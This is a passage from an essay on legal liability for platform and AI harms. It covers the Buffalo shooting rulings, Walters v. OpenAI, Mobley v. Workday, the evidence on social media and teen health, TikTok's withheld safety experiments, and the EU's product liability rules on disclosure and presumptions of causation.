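In 2022, a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued the platforms he had used, arguing that the platforms' designs encouraged compulsive use, promoted extreme content and helped to radicalise him. The victims were third parties, since their claims did not depend on having used the platforms.

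New York's highest court dismissed the Buffalo shooting cases against social media companies on 23 November 2026. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports a four-to-three vote. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes the split as closer to three, one and three, because Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the result but wrote separately and agreed with much of the dissent.

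The majority dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230, because the plaintiffs never specified in their complaints which of these companies' features were addictive. More importantly, it dismissed the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit for lack of causation. It held that even if everything in the complaints was true, the shooting was not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how these companies designed their platforms, and that the shooter's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain".

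More evidence about the platforms' objectives would therefore probably not have saved the case. The majority took the allegations as true and still dismissed it because the connection between the platforms' design and the deaths was too remote.

Halligan accepted that the complaints properly alleged addictive design. But the shooter had planned the attack carefully, and she knew of no court that had held that provocative content legally caused a violent crime. She also worried that liability would be almost unlimited if it could rest on a correlation between social media use and any harm a user later did. The dissenters thought the families had alleged enough to continue, and pointed to the shooter's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict".

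A footnote limits the ruling to cases in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly, so users in New York can still bring cases like K.G.M.'s. The ruling also doesn't rule out every claim by outsiders, because other people's choices don't always break the chain of causation. A driver who follows the planner on to a residential street is doing what the company expects and wants, so the driver's choice isn't extraordinary.

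Outsiders can also lose when the causal path is short. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist who had asked about a lawsuit that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 because the journalist had not believed the statement and Walters had proved neither loss nor negligence. Every developer knows that its model will sometimes produce false statements, so treating the release of such a model as negligence would come close to strict liability. Under Ayres and Balkin's duty of care, Walters would still have to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken.

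In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In 2024, a federal judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The judge decided only that the claim was plausible, though Hilbert describes the ruling as holding a company liable. A later order allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. If the theory succeeds, applicants can sue the company that built the system instead of suing each employer separately.

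### The scientific objection to the verdicts

A Meta spokesperson said in response to K.G.M.'s case that no single app can account for teenagers' mental health problems. Some well-known research supports a broader version of this objection. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, the US National Academies (2023) concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

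The evidence is mixed. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. This is better evidence of cause than a survey correlation, but the effect is small, and Facebook had no algorithmic feed in 2004.

Plaintiffs also say companies have had evidence of their own. Reuters reported in November 2025 on court filings about a Meta project called Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then abandoned the work. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. That explanation has some merit, because people who know they have given up Facebook may well expect to feel better, but if Meta doubted the result, it could have run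 a better experiment.

The plaintiffs mainly answer that a court has to decide what happened to one person. Suppose a design lowers the well-being of 2% of teenagers by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, which many studies would miss, even though tens of thousands of teenagers in a population of several million are seriously harmed. A small average effect therefore neither refutes nor supports the K.G.M. verdict, and the plaintiff still needs good evidence that she was one of the people affected.

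### Can it cause the harm, and did it cause this one?

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts separate whether a product can cause a kind of harm at all (general causation) from whether it caused the claimant's illness (specific causation). A claimant with depression, for example, normally has to prove both, because the product can't have caused her depression if it can't cause depression in anyone.

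An example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 teenagers develop a disorder without a particular feature, and 150 in every 1,000 develop it with the feature. The relative risk, R, is 150/100 = 1.5. If the feature only adds new cases, the chance that it caused any given case among its users is

(R − 1) / R = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant must show a probability above one half that the feature caused the harm, which corresponds to a relative risk above 2. On the statistics alone, that probability is one third for each of the 150 claimants, so all of them would lose, although the feature harmed 50 of them. At the same rate, it would harm 50,000 people among a million users.

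Individual evidence can change the odds. A claimant has a better case than the average suggests if her symptoms began soon after heavy use, eased when she stopped and returned when she started again, but a long family history of the disorder weakens her case. The formula underestimates the harm if the feature makes existing cases start earlier or become more severe. Courts disagree about whether to treat a doubling of the risk as a threshold.

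California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, which need not be the only cause. This helps plaintiffs who have several problems in their lives, as most teenagers with depression do. But it gives juries so much discretion that two could reasonably reach different answers on the same medical records.

Aggregate claims avoid much of this difficulty. A state that proves the feature caused 50,000 extra cases doesn't need to identify which ones, because it is asking for a programme that would serve all of them. Claims by the residents of a street are also easier to prove, since the residents can film the cars that the planner sent.

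### TikTok's experiments

New York's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that TikTok gave children a "placebo" safety feature. News outlets reported the allegation in October 2026, after a judge unsealed that part of the complaint (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). No court had ruled on the allegation when it became public.

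TikTok's Algo Refresh feature was supposed to reset a user's recommendations. New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users a version that did nothing, without telling them, and compared them with users who got the working version. The alleged purpose was to measure how the feature affected time on the site and advertising revenue. The complaint quotes an internal chat in which a product manager objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to provide transparency and control. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests its features.

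A placebo group is sensible experimental design because it separates the effect of resetting the feed from the effect of believing it has changed. But people in a drug trial know they may get a placebo. If the allegation is true, these users had asked for protection and wrongly thought they had it. That would be strong evidence for a claim of deception but weaker evidence of injury, since the measures in the complaint are of engagement and revenue.

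This experiment is easily confused with another TikTok experiment, which Bloomberg had reported in August. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it from flooding users with harmful content, but kept about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to see whether the safer feed was less "sticky" (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*). These users had not asked for the change and had no reason to know it existed.

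One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. According to an internal TikTok document, the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". In his last two weeks, his account received 7,563 videos. According to the document, 73% of them had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke the rules.

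This is unusually direct evidence for a court on several points. TikTok was already running a safer version for the other 90%, which shows that it was feasible. The company also knew it was withholding the change. According to the complaint, it chose the group at random. If so, an expert could estimate what the safer version would have shown a user like Nasca by looking at similar users who had it.

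That comparison would show how the change affected people's feeds, but not whether Nasca would have lived. TikTok apparently used the experiment to measure engagement. It could also help establish general causation if someone could lawfully link the two groups to health records, because the groups are large enough to detect even quite rare harms. A platform might also argue under Section 230 that filtering videos is a publishing decision rather than a design choice.

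### Getting the evidence and getting it admitted

American claimants have strong powers to obtain documents like these, but usually only after their case survives a motion to dismiss. They can then demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the case, including internal experiments and sometimes source code, under a court order that keeps it confidential. A claimant who needs internal documents to write a convincing complaint may therefore never get far enough to obtain them. This makes outside audits valuable even when they can't prove the whole case. For example, the complaints against Discord and Twitch failed because they didn't identify specific features, which anyone with an account could have described.

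Secrecy also limits the use of evidence from one case in another. A court had sealed the TikTok document that Bloomberg reported on, and many of the documents in the states' cases remain sealed or heavily redacted. Each new claimant may therefore have to litigate again for access to the same documents.

Test results normally reach a jury through an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and uses reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Judges commonly ask whether others have tested the method, whether experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. State courts have their own versions of these rules.

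Courts would probably accept some methods for testing objectives more readily than others. A randomised experiment with a published plan should be accepted with little trouble, and replays of an AI agent can at least show how often each result occurred. A score for how "intentional" a system is would probably be rejected, because its thresholds are provisional and there is no evidence that two assessors would agree. An objective inferred from a model's behaviour falls somewhere in between. The expert could give the method's accuracy on known cases, but would have to admit that other objectives fit the same behaviour.

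A proposed addition, Rule 707, would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published it for comment in August 2025. If the residents asked an AI model to estimate how many cars the planner had diverted and submitted the estimate without an expert, they would have to show that the model's data and method were sound. This seems right, because the other side can't cross-examine a model. The residents shouldn't need to make the same showing for the planner's own logs if they offer them only to show which routes it recommended, since those recommendations are the conduct in dispute.

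The European Union has gone further in helping claimants. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A substantial update can count as a new product, which matters for systems that change every few weeks. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, including a bystander.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is a database or a set of model weights. The company can also ask for the claimant's evidence.

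Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but provides several presumptions:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
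| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The fourth could matter most for claims like K.G.M.'s, because it lets a claimant move from general to specific causation without ruling out every other explanation. The company would instead have to show that something else was responsible. The fifth resembles Bathaee's sliding scale, since it lowers the standard of proof when a system is hard to understand. Under the directive's recitals, the claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

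These rules cover only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. They don't cover discrimination, so a rejected job applicant can't use them. The Commission proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some discrimination claims, but withdrew it in 2025.
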